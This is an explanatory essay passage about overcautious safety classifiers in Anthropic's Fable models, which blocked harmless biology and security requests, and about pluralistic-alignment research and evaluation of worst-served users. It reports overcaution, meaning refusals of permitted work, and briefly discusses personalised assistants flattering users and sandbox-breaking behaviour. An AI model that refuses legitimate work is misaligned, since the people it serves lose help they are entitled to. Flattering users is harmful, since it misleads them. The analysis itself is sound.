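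Fable 5 drew odder complaints. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a June 2026 news report, lists a bug report from someone who couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for non-research laboratories. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

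People who build language models had a different grievance. Anthropic at first concealed a safeguard that limited Fable's help with their work, and users who didn't know about it couldn't contest it. The company later apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

None of these accounts shows how often the classifiers err. Most come from people who file bug reports or post about AI, and a nurse who couldn't get help with a lab result would probably do neither.

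At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted. But if security professionals and biologists accounted for 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

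The system card for Fable 5.1 comes closer to measuring false positives. Anthropic took cybersecurity conversations from earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which are less restricted. This test probably misses the hardest cases, because the conversation alone can't establish whether a penetration tester has the client's permission.

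### What happens after a block

A blocked request usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the Claude apps send the request to an Opus model and tell the user about the switch. Anthropic expects Opus to answer most legitimate requests helpfully, though Opus has its own safeguards and may block them too.

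How much a specialist loses depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in open-source software in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But in a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos wrote a working exploit in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. Fable's substitute for cybersecurity is Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.

Blocks also cause smaller problems. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and a file or search result can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Outside developers who build on Fable get no substitute answer unless they set one up. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point, so a biologist can pay for a request that the classifier wrongly blocked. Anthropic says the charge disrupts coordinated attacks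 on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarer in biology.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has loosened the classifiers several times since July 2026. It announced the September changes in *Made with Fable 5.1*, and Pogorelec (2026) reported the November changes in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

| Date | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
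|---|---|---|
| August | Narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer switches to Opus over biology |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 |

If these figures can be combined, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16 cybersecurity requests for every 100 that Fable 5 blocked, and about 9 biology requests for every 100 blocked at launch. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products.

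Some of the improvement came from more accurate classifiers. In the invented example, suppose retraining moves the centre of the professionals' curve from 3 to 2. At a threshold of 3, the classifier now blocks 16% of their harmless requests instead of 50%, and still catches 98 of the 100 harmful ones. This is how Anthropic could keep a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and still reduce false positives. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which means many of the earlier blocks were avoidable.

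The September improvement also came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users receive. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, so the file type gives a clue about intent that the wording of a request can't. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, but they are still blocked.

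The August update helped people with everyday questions the most. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets might well have triggered the launch version of the biology classifier, but the update was meant to let through questions about symptoms and lab results. It also gave clinicians more help. A toxicologist gained much less, because toxicology stayed on the list of restricted subjects along with virology and molecular design. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. As the total number of blocks falls, specialists probably make up a growing share of them.

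Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out many of these people. The system card defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier isn't intended to block, so blocking a chemist who is developing a medicine counts as correct, even though the request was harmless.

More data of the same kind can fix only some of these errors. Retraining helped with recognisably harmless requests, such as a question about a lab result. For penetration testing, Anthropic says that a legitimate request differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, so the company has started asking users for that information.

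### Proving a profession

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals less restrictive classifiers. When Helton applied in April, the program had only one level of access, and Anthropic approved him within a few days. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers and opened Mythos to the program's members. It also said the company's generally available models block "most cyber work".

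| Tier | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Anthropic checks identity, the work and security controls |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same checks, with stricter requirements |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | In-depth review together with the US government |

Applicants describe their security work, prove who they are and confirm that they meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company aims to respond within seven business days. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A good researcher may therefore be rejected because of where their organisation operates, for reasons unrelated to their work.

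The listed requirements don't include publications, qualifications or a previous employer, so an independent researcher without a track record can apply. A self-taught researcher probably finds it harder to prove what they do than an employee of a known security firm does. There seem to be no public figures on how many applicants from either group Anthropic rejects.

The rules themselves put people who work independently at a clearer disadvantage. Anthropic tells bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws in companies' products, to apply as individuals, which limits them to Defense Access. But it classifies bug bounties as high-risk dual use, alongside penetration testing. If Defense Access covers only defensive work, as its name suggests, a bounty hunter could pass verification and still be blocked.

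Membership also covers only work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. Work on a customer's systems requires separate approval, and only the administrator of an approved organisation can apply for it. That suits a security company but not a freelance penetration tester, who works almost entirely on other people's systems.

Another route is to give people the results of the work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, from Anthropic, argues that this is much less risky because a user who receives only a security alert or a repair for a flaw can't steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic's Claude Security product works this way. Customers don't have to join the verification program, but they do need an enterprise subscription, so the product is little help to a volunteer who maintains free software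 alone. That volunteer can, however, now use Fable to look for flaws in their own source code.

Biologists had to wait longer for their own program. In August, two months after Fable's launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to Opus models for now. It also said that an access program developed with the US government had enrolled its first participants. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

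Verifying users' professions can't help people who have non-work reasons for asking. A patient with a rare disease might study drug design because no company is working on a treatment. Their questions could be as technical as a chemist's and matter more to them, but they have no laboratory or relevant employer to list when they apply for verification.

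## Training on differing preferences without merging them

Proving their profession may help a toxicologist whom a classifier blocks, but not the woman with the blood-pressure tablets. She got a long answer because developers merged raters' choices into a single score. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to avoid this merging so that an AI system reflects people's differing values and preferences instead of an average.

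### Three aims, and which one helps an unusual user

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and distinguishes three aims, illustrating them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

| Aim | Answer to the question about streets | What an unusual user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism: show the range of views that people hold | Sets out the cases for expanding, expanding with exemptions, and leaving things as they are | Their view among others, if somebody included it |
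| Steerable pluralism: follow a stated view or priority | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if asked to | An answer that fits, if they can state the need and the model interprets it correctly |
| Distributional pluralism: give each answer as often as the population does | Favours the three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | The answer they want about as often as it is popular |

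Matching the population's spread of preferences helps an unusual user least. Suppose 70% of people always want a long answer about ibuprofen and 30% always want a short one. An assistant that matches this split gives everyone the long answer 70% of the time, so only 58% of its answers suit the person who asked (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always giving the long answer would suit 70%. With matching, someone whose preference is shared by 1% of people would get the right answer 1% of the time. Matching the spread makes more sense for a model that simulates an opinion survey.

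Showing a range of views can help people with rare opinions on contested questions. But it doesn't help someone who needs short sentences, because every extra view makes the answer longer.

Steerability is more useful to the woman with the tablets, although she still has to state her need. With personalisation, she might not have to, because the system works out what each person wants. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate goal, because predicting individuals' preferences well doesn't show that a system represents a population.

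### Training for the worst-off cluster

A different approach keeps one assistant for everyone but trains it to protect whichever group fares worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed an early version that doesn't need to know who the raters are:

1. The developer chooses a number of clusters and gives each its own reward model. Each rater joins the cluster whose reward model makes that rater's choices most probable, and each reward model then learns from its members' choices. These two operations repeat until the clusters settle.
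2. The method calculates the average reward that the assistant's current answers earn from each cluster's reward model, and picks the cluster with the lowest.
3. It trains the assistant to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then returns to the second step.

The objective of this training does not depend on cluster size. In the earlier two-answer example, nine in ten users slightly preferred A (0.6 against 0.5), while the rest valued B at 1 and A at 0. Pooled training favoured A. Without the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would give A about 45% of the time and B about 55%, giving both groups an average utility of 0.545. The result would be the same if only one user in 1,000 needed B.

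That is attractive for unusual users, but it can leave everyone else much worse off. If 999 users valued A at 1 and B at 0, and one user valued them the other way round, the method would still give everybody B half the time.

The example also assumes we know everyone's utilities, but Shirali and colleagues pointed out that choices don't reveal how well off people are to begin with. Adding 5 points to every score in one cluster's reward model changes none of its predictions, but could stop that cluster from counting as the worst-off.

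To show why pooling needed replacing, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with opposing tastes. They fitted a single reward model to everyone's choices and varied the sizes of the groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

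These figures are for the pooled reward model, not MaxMin-RLHF. Most of the minority's loss was already present when the majority was only twice its size.

Chakraborty and colleagues report how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of an assistant trained with MaxMin-RLHF to those of the starting model. Across three pairs of groups, every group's win rate was between 54.5% and 60%. The fairest comparison is with pooled training on 1:1 data, which achieved 52–56%, because MaxMin-RLHF was apparently also trained on evenly split groups. Pooled training on 10:1 data gave the minority groups only 45–46%. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between MaxMin-RLHF and pooled training on 1:1 data could be chance.

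The clustering worked perfectly, but the task was easy because there were only 60 raters and the method was given the number of groups, which was two. In a smaller test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups, a modest result because a review can be both positive and short.

### A simulation without a majority

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also sorted raters into clusters and gave each cluster its own reward model. These models predicted choices with 67.9% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for a pooled model. They conclude that majority preferences dominate pooled training, which serves minorities poorly.

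Their simulation had no majority, however. Of its 60 raters, 20 wanted answers of 20–35 words, 20 wanted 60–90 words, and 20 wanted technical answers of 40–60 words. The researchers nevertheless call one group the majority and the other two minorities. When three equal groups want incompatible things, a single score can't fit them all. The experiment shows that merging conflicting preferences makes predictions worse, but it can't show how being small affects a group.

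The starting figure of 46.9% is also odd, since random guessing would average 50%. Gopinadh and colleagues tested on a quarter of the raters, or roughly 240 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The pooled model may have learned nothing useful, in which case almost any working model would look much better by comparison.

They call the setting noise-free, although the raters followed their own group's preference only 80–85% of the time. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but with about 80 test comparisons per group, that change could be due to chance. They trained only reward models, not an assistant, so we don't know whether anyone would have received better answers.

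### When developers know the groups

Developers don't need clustering if they already know which group each rater belongs to. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group's name to each prompt and adapt direct preference optimisation. Their method gives each group a weight. It draws a comparison, measures how badly the assistant predicted it, and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the error. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the assistant more strongly for groups with higher weights. Comparisons from small groups are drawn less often, so each one counts for more.

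This improved results for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions. But a group can be hard to predict for reasons that more weight in training won't fix. If its members choose at random, the average prediction error can't fall below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while the error for a group with clear preferences can get close to zero. The weights may therefore shift towards careless raters and away from people with an unusual but consistent need.

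Brodkey and colleagues, whose coffee experiment used people's group memberships, worked out how much data such methods need. Their guarantee covers overlapping groups, and adding more groups requires little extra data. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. If 1,000 members are enough, a group that makes up 10% of the population requires about 10,000 randomly chosen raters, while a group of 0.1% requires about a million. Developers also have to name every group before training starts.

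One option is to recruit small groups deliberately, and another is to use a few labels to predict many more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 labelled examples from people aged 18–24 in Africa to predict how that group would label about 27,000 pairs of answers. In seven of eight set-ups, training on the predicted labels produced answers closer to those the group had chosen than training on all the group's own labels did. However, the study measured closeness by text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the new answers.

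The data for that experiment came from PRISM, in which about 1,500 people chatted with language models, rated the answers, and gave details about themselves. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to look for differences between groups that an average hides. They trained a small Llama model in the ordinary way and measured how much more probable it made the answers people preferred than the ones they rejected. This margin tended to be smaller for education groups with fewer raters. The pattern comes from real people's choices, but it doesn't show whether the cause was scarce data or these groups being outvoted.

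MixDPO lets β, the parameter for how decisively people choose, vary from one comparison to the next, and it needs no group labels. On PRISM, it raised the average margin across groups while keeping the overall margin about the same. But it trains only one assistant, so people who want opposite answers to the same prompt still compete.

### Inferring one person's preferences

Personal reward models are meant to use a few of a person's earlier choices to predict what that person will prefer. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several designs on 1,287 PRISM participants. They trained the models on half of the participants and tested them on the rest, who first supplied a few choices.

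| Method | How it represents a person | Accuracy for people absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Not at all | 64.2% |
| VPL (variational preference learning) | As a list of numbers calculated from their past choices | 64.0% |
| PAL (pluralistic alignment) | As a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences | 61.4% |
| MRM (meta reward modelling) | As weights on two shared scoring functions | 64.9% |

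Cai and colleagues' own method, MRM, trains on many people's preferences to find starting weights that need only a single small adjustment, based on someone's first few choices, to fit that person well. It also gives extra influence to people whose preferences are hard to learn. With a newer underlying model, its accuracy reached 65.2%.

This is a small gain over pooling, which ignores who the user is, and the two older methods showed no gain. Richer data helped somewhat. On a set of Reddit post summaries, where each new person supplied 50 choices, accuracy rose from 67.8% with pooling to 69.6% with MRM.

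MRM's accuracy was only about 38% for the worst-served tenth of PRISM participants, which is worse than chance. These people could have unusual preferences that the method gets backwards, or the low figure could be due to luck. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%. Researchers would have to test the same people on new comparisons to find out whether their preferences are unusual.

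*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a person's past choices into the model's prompt alongside the new question. Training on many people's choices teaches the model to use the ones in its prompt. No suitable real dataset existed, so the researchers generated over a million preferences with language models.

They then tried FSPO on 50 real people, who made some choices before comparing answers to 11 new questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to an ordinarily fine-tuned version's 72% of the time. This is the best direct evidence here that a few choices can improve the answers real people get. The questions mostly asked for recommendations, where tastes differ and mistakes do little harm.

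Singh and colleagues report that FSPO reaches 82.8% accuracy on PRISM, against 61.7% for pooling. Cai and colleagues didn't test FSPO, but none of the personalised methods they tested exceeded 65.3% on the same dataset. Their figures are averages over 20 random splits of the participants, while Singh and colleagues give their result in a short appendix with few details. Cai and colleagues' lower figures are the safer guide until someone tests FSPO and the other methods under the same conditions.

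FSPO's training data also leaves little room for unusual people. Singh and colleagues regenerated the data when simulated users disagreed too much, because the model learns from what people have in common. They also suggest removing real users whose choices are "too noisy", which, like the spam filters, could exclude sincere people with unusual preferences.

Larger models haven't solved the problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of individual preferences, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

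### Choices that leave out the right answer

Raters can express preferences only among the answers they are shown. If a rater who needs two plain sentences has to choose between two long, friendly answers, the choice contains no sign of that need, so no later calculation can recover it.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in ordinary preference data. The study surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers that reflected different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within each country. But 21 language models, answering the same everyday prompts in English, nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression,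 and their range of answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned to follow any of the four kinds of values better than models trained on answers from all 21 models.

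Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. They also showed that standard training methods couldn't learn these value differences from PRISM's original answers. So personal reward models may have made so little progress on PRISM partly because people were choosing between similar answers.

However, asking for diverse values won't necessarily produce answers that differ in length or in how literal they are. The candidate answers can cover a need only if somebody has first thought of it or asked people about it.

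### The rarest user

If one person in 1,000 holds a preference, a random sample of 1,500 raters, about the size of PRISM, has a 22% chance of including nobody who holds it. For a sample of 60, the chance is 94%.

Even if one such person takes part, a clustering method with a fixed number of clusters has to assign them to one of those clusters, whether or not it fits. MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off cluster, so it doesn't protect someone the assistant serves badly if their cluster is well served overall. Adding clusters would help only up to a point, because a cluster of one or two raters provides too little data for a reliable reward model.

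The system has no data on someone who has never used it. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) represents each known user as a shared set of preferences plus a personal adjustment. A new user who gives no description gets only the shared part, so personalisation does not change the woman's first answer about ibuprofen. She can write a description of her needs, which raises the question of steerability again.

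After that, a rare user still has to provide more evidence than a typical one. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a need that leads them to choose the plainer of two answers 99% of the time, while everyone else does so 10% of the time. After a user has chosen the plainer answer three times in a row, the chance that they have the need is only about 49%. A fourth choice raises it to 91%. It is reasonable for the system to treat the user as ordinary at first, since most people who choose the plainer answer once or twice are ordinary, but it will serve the rare user badly in the meantime. Choices that don't involve plainness provide no evidence about this need, however many the user makes.

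A developer can speed this up by asking more useful questions or asking different people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) analyses how to allocate a limited number of questions so that averaging doesn't obscure the needs of priority groups.

Another shortcut is to score answers partly by the standards of users who resemble the current one. *P-GenRM* (2026) does this and reached 65.21% accuracy with every group weighted equally. For someone with no close matches, the most similar users may share their age or way of writing but not their need. The assistant then answers by stereotype, as the models did when they gave more cautious advice to people who disclosed autism.

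Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating any change after disclosure as success. They recommend checking whether answers moved towards what the group actually prefers:

improvement = distance between default answers and the group's preferences − distance between adapted answers and the group's preferences

In the invitation dilemma, models recommended staying home 35% of the time by default and 74% of the time to autistic users. If 45% of autistic people would prefer to stay home, the default would be off by 10 points and the adapted advice by 29, so adapting would have made the match 19 points worse. Nobody has measured the actual percentage, and without it we can't tell whether the adaptation helped. Even advice that matches the group well could be wrong for an individual, as the disagreement among the autistic participants showed.

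### Flattery, echo chambers and other objections

A personal reward model learns what someone chooses, which isn't always what helps them. If a user regularly prefers answers that agree with them, training on their choices rewards flattery. Pooling many people's ratings offers some protection, because most raters don't share that user's hopes or mistakes.

Gârbacea replies that personalisation should have limits. She would let assistants freely adapt their tone, length, format and level of expertise, require safeguards for sensitive subjects and vulnerable people, and keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone. The woman could then get a shorter answer about ibuprofen, but not a different answer about whether it is safe. These limits are sensible, but they don't prevent all flattery. An assistant can keep every fact the same and still praise a weak business plan because its user likes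 a warm tone.

The limits also exclude some people whom personalisation is supposed to help. A penetration tester's blocked requests fall under safety rules, so they would stay blocked. If developers count autistic people as vulnerable, safeguards could bring back the extra caution that some of them find infantilising.

Personalised answers could also create echo chambers. Singh and colleagues avoided political and moral questions partly for this reason, and acknowledge that FSPO does nothing to prevent them. Gârbacea suggests requiring some diversity of viewpoints, and notes that many users don't want an echo chamber and could say so.

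She also argues that pooled assistants narrow debate in their own way, citing research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This finding is a fair warning about today's assistants, but it doesn't show that pooling caused the neutrality or that personalisation would be better.

The objection about average quality has the clearest support in the data. Ramesh and colleagues concede that training for the worst-served group may lower average quality, and they explore a compromise between the two goals. Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making answers worse for the majority. But PAL predicted PRISM participants' choices less accurately than the pooled reward did, so personalisation based on too little information can be worse than none. A cautious developer might use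 the pooled reward until a user has supplied enough choices to personalise from. This would protect most users, but those with unusual preferences would wait longer for a model that suits them.

Cost is a weaker objection, since Gârbacea points to software that runs thousands of small personal add-ons to a model on a single graphics processor. Information about each person is the scarce resource, and collecting more of it creates a privacy risk because even preferences about style can reveal someone's health or politics.

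### What the evidence supports, and what assistants use

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed, 29 stated one of the three aims and named a real population whose judgments defined success. Some tested more than one combination of aim and population, for a total of 38. Only 14 of the 38 concerned subgroups, such as age or religious groups, and none tested whether answers cover the range of views within a subgroup.

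Results for a whole population can't replace these tests. If 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50% but is badly wrong about both groups. Current evidence therefore supports claims about broad, surveyed groups much better than claims about rare users.

Commercial assistants already adapt to individuals through custom instructions, settings and memory, as Brodkey and colleagues point out. These features can work by adding text about the user to a shared model's prompt, so we can't infer from them whether the company kept differing preferences apart when training the model. We can't infer this from the experiments with MaxMin-RLHF, FSPO and MixDPO either, because they used research models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest commercial systems.

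## Testing for the worst-served users

Developers can't tell whether personal reward models or group weights help rare users unless they test on enough of those users. They can learn very little about these users from a single average score. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, and an update cuts this to 50% for 1% of users. That drop alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points. If the same update improves accuracy by half a point for everyone else, the average rises by about 0.2 points, and the developer will probably release it.

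Breaking down the results afterwards doesn't help much, because a random test of 1,000 users contains only about 10 members of that 1%. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p, measured on n independent answers, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With one question per person and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for those 10 people is about 25 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points requires 246 members of the group, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 24,600 users. A developer who knows where to find such people can recruit 246 of them directly.

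The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for very small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If 8 of 10 answers are right, the usual formula gives a range from 55% to 105%, and if all 10 are right, it gives a range of zero width. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, gives 49–94% in the first case and 72–100% in the second. However, the Wilson interval can't make up for missing people. Asking the same few people more questions can't either, because one person's questions tend to succeed or fail together.

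### Three measures on one set of scores

Suppose graders score an assistant's answers to 1,000 medical questions. A complete, correct answer gets 100, one that leaves out something important gets 50, and a wrong answer or a refusal gets 0. The graders then repeat the questions from two small groups, changing one thing for each group. They rewrite the first group's questions from African American English (AAE) into mainstream English, and they remove the second group's request for answers in two short sentences.

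| Questions | Number | Score 100 | Score 50 | Score 0 | Mean | Mean after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 940 | 800 | 110 | 30 | 91.0 | not repeated |
| Written in AAE | 40 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Ask for two short sentences | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 120 | 40 | 90.0 | |

Worst-group accuracy is the share of fully correct answers in the group where that share is lowest. Here it is 50%, for the people who want short sentences, compared with 84% overall. This measure is easy to understand, but it can exaggerate differences when there are many small groups. If 20 groups of 10 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, there is about an even chance that at least one group will score 50% or less.

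The mean of the worst 5% of cases doesn't require dividing users into groups. The 50 lowest scores are the 40 zeros and ten of the 50s, so their mean is 10. This measures how bad the worst answers are, but not who gets them. Here, 30 of the 40 zeros went to people with neither trait. An assistant that failed people at random could have the same score as one that always failed the same people. Averaging each person's scores over many questions, and then taking the mean for the worst 5% of people, would help to tell these assistants apart.

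A paired test changes only one thing about the user, such as their dialect or a need they state, and compares the answers. Changing the dialect of the AAE questions raised that group's mean score by 7.5 points, so dialect accounts for most of its gap. Removing the request for short sentences raised the mean of the group that made it by only 5 points, leaving it 26 points behind users with neither trait. The users in this second group may be asking harder questions. They are still the worst served, but handling their request better would close only a small part of the gap.

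Paired tests also need fewer questions, because the difficulty of each question cancels out. Suppose an assistant answers the same 250 questions in two dialects. It gets 25 right only in mainstream English and 10 right only in AAE, so its accuracy is 6 points lower in AAE. Treating each pair's difference as one measurement, as Bowyer and colleagues describe, gives a margin of error of 4.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If each dialect were tested on a separate set of 250 questions, with accuracies of 80% and 74%, the margin of error would be 7.4 points, which is too wide to rule out chance.

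Researchers can run a paired test, which compares a model's answers to a prompt and to a rewritten version of it, without finding any members of the group. But the rewriting must be realistic, and African American English (AAE) produced by applying rules often wasn't. A difference between the answers also isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for short sentences should get a different answer.

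### Rare diseases, reported by rarity

Medicine offers a clear example of what an average can hide. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 2,000 patient records. Given a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, each system suggested possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the first suggestion was right. Ultra-rare diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

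| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Of the eight small models tested, Llama did best on ultra-rare diseases. A test that sampled patients in proportion to how common their diseases are would contain few ultra-rare cases, so its average would be close to the first column.

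The matching program did worst of the four on the less rare diseases but best on the ultra-rare ones, which suggests that ultra-rare diseases aren't simply harder to recognise from the findings. However, its lead over DeepSeek is small enough to be chance, and its profiles share sources with the patient records. Jiang and colleagues got 25.6% after removing the direct overlap, but a stricter check lowered the figure to 5.2%. DeepSeek's score may also be too high, because the model returned no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those tended to be harder.

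These results aren't evidence against pooled preferences, since diagnosis depends on medical knowledge, which models learn largely from text. The obvious explanation is that little has been written about ultra-rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text and still found a gap, but they had too few matched pairs to rule this out. The gap was considerably narrower for the much larger DeepSeek model, so at least part of the failure seems fixable.

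Endorsing only a model's most confident diagnoses can't fully protect these patients if the model is rarely right. For example, if it is right in 4.6% of cases and the developer endorses the most confident 10% of its diagnoses, at most 46% of those can be right, however good the confidence scores are.

A confidence threshold can also exclude patients for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used the gap between the matching program's top two scores to decide which diagnoses to endorse. They endorsed none for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although the program was right about 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. People at a first appointment or without access to a specialist would often be in this group.

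Proving that such a system works would be harder still. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the 10% of cases where the system is most confident would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, but the collection they sampled from has 4,780.

### Languages with little text

Some multilingual tests also report results for each language, including the worst served. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on 30 languages. In one task, the model translates an English text into another language and back, and three other models judge how much of the meaning survived. Translation quality correlated strongly with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages (0.86 on a logarithmic scale). English makes up 41% of that collection and Fijian about 0.0001%. The disadvantage for languages with little text is shrinking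 with successive models, so this failure too seems at least partly fixable.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used a similar method in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They translated texts through sequences of languages and back to English. Leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of well-resourced languages but below 50 on poorly resourced ones. Translators generally consider a score above 80 fit for use.

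They also argue that popular multilingual tests mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. Among six models, scores on a translated mathematics test had almost no correlation with users' ratings, while scores for round-trip translation had a correlation of 0.94. But the ratings covered only seven widely used languages, including Chinese, French and Spanish, so we don't know whether round-trip translation scores track what speakers of little-used languages value.

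The wording and scoring of a test can also create false gaps. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did 17.6% worse in French than in English, and that the other models also struggled with French but did well in Russian. There is plenty of French text to train on, so the test itself is a likely cause. The paper attributes part of such gaps to translation errors and details of the evaluation.

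A company's list of supported languages is a poor substitute for testing. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) tested models on 203 languages and found that claims to support a poorly resourced language didn't predict whether a model was usable in it. Anthropic first reported the accuracy gap between English and several such languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Deciding whose preferences to collect next

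Once a developer knows whom the data represent badly, it can direct its next round of questions to those people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes a way to choose the questions. A language model first predicts how each person would choose between pairs of answers. The developer can ask people about only some of the pairs, so it uses the predictions for the rest.

For each person, the method calculates a score u, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels held for them. Asking about a pair reduces that pair's error to zero. The method repeatedly picks the question with the greatest value, which is roughly proportional to

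e × w × (u + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here e is the model's estimated error on that question, w is the person's priority, and ρ controls how much extra weight goes to people whom the labels represent badly. When ρ is 1, nobody gets extra weight. When ρ is −5, a question for someone with a score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question for someone with a score of 0.9.

The main tests bought answers to 20% of the questions. In the collection of African personas, with equal priorities and ρ at 1, the scores were:

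| Choice of questions | Average person | Worst-represented 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% |
| By the method | 90.4% | 87.5% |

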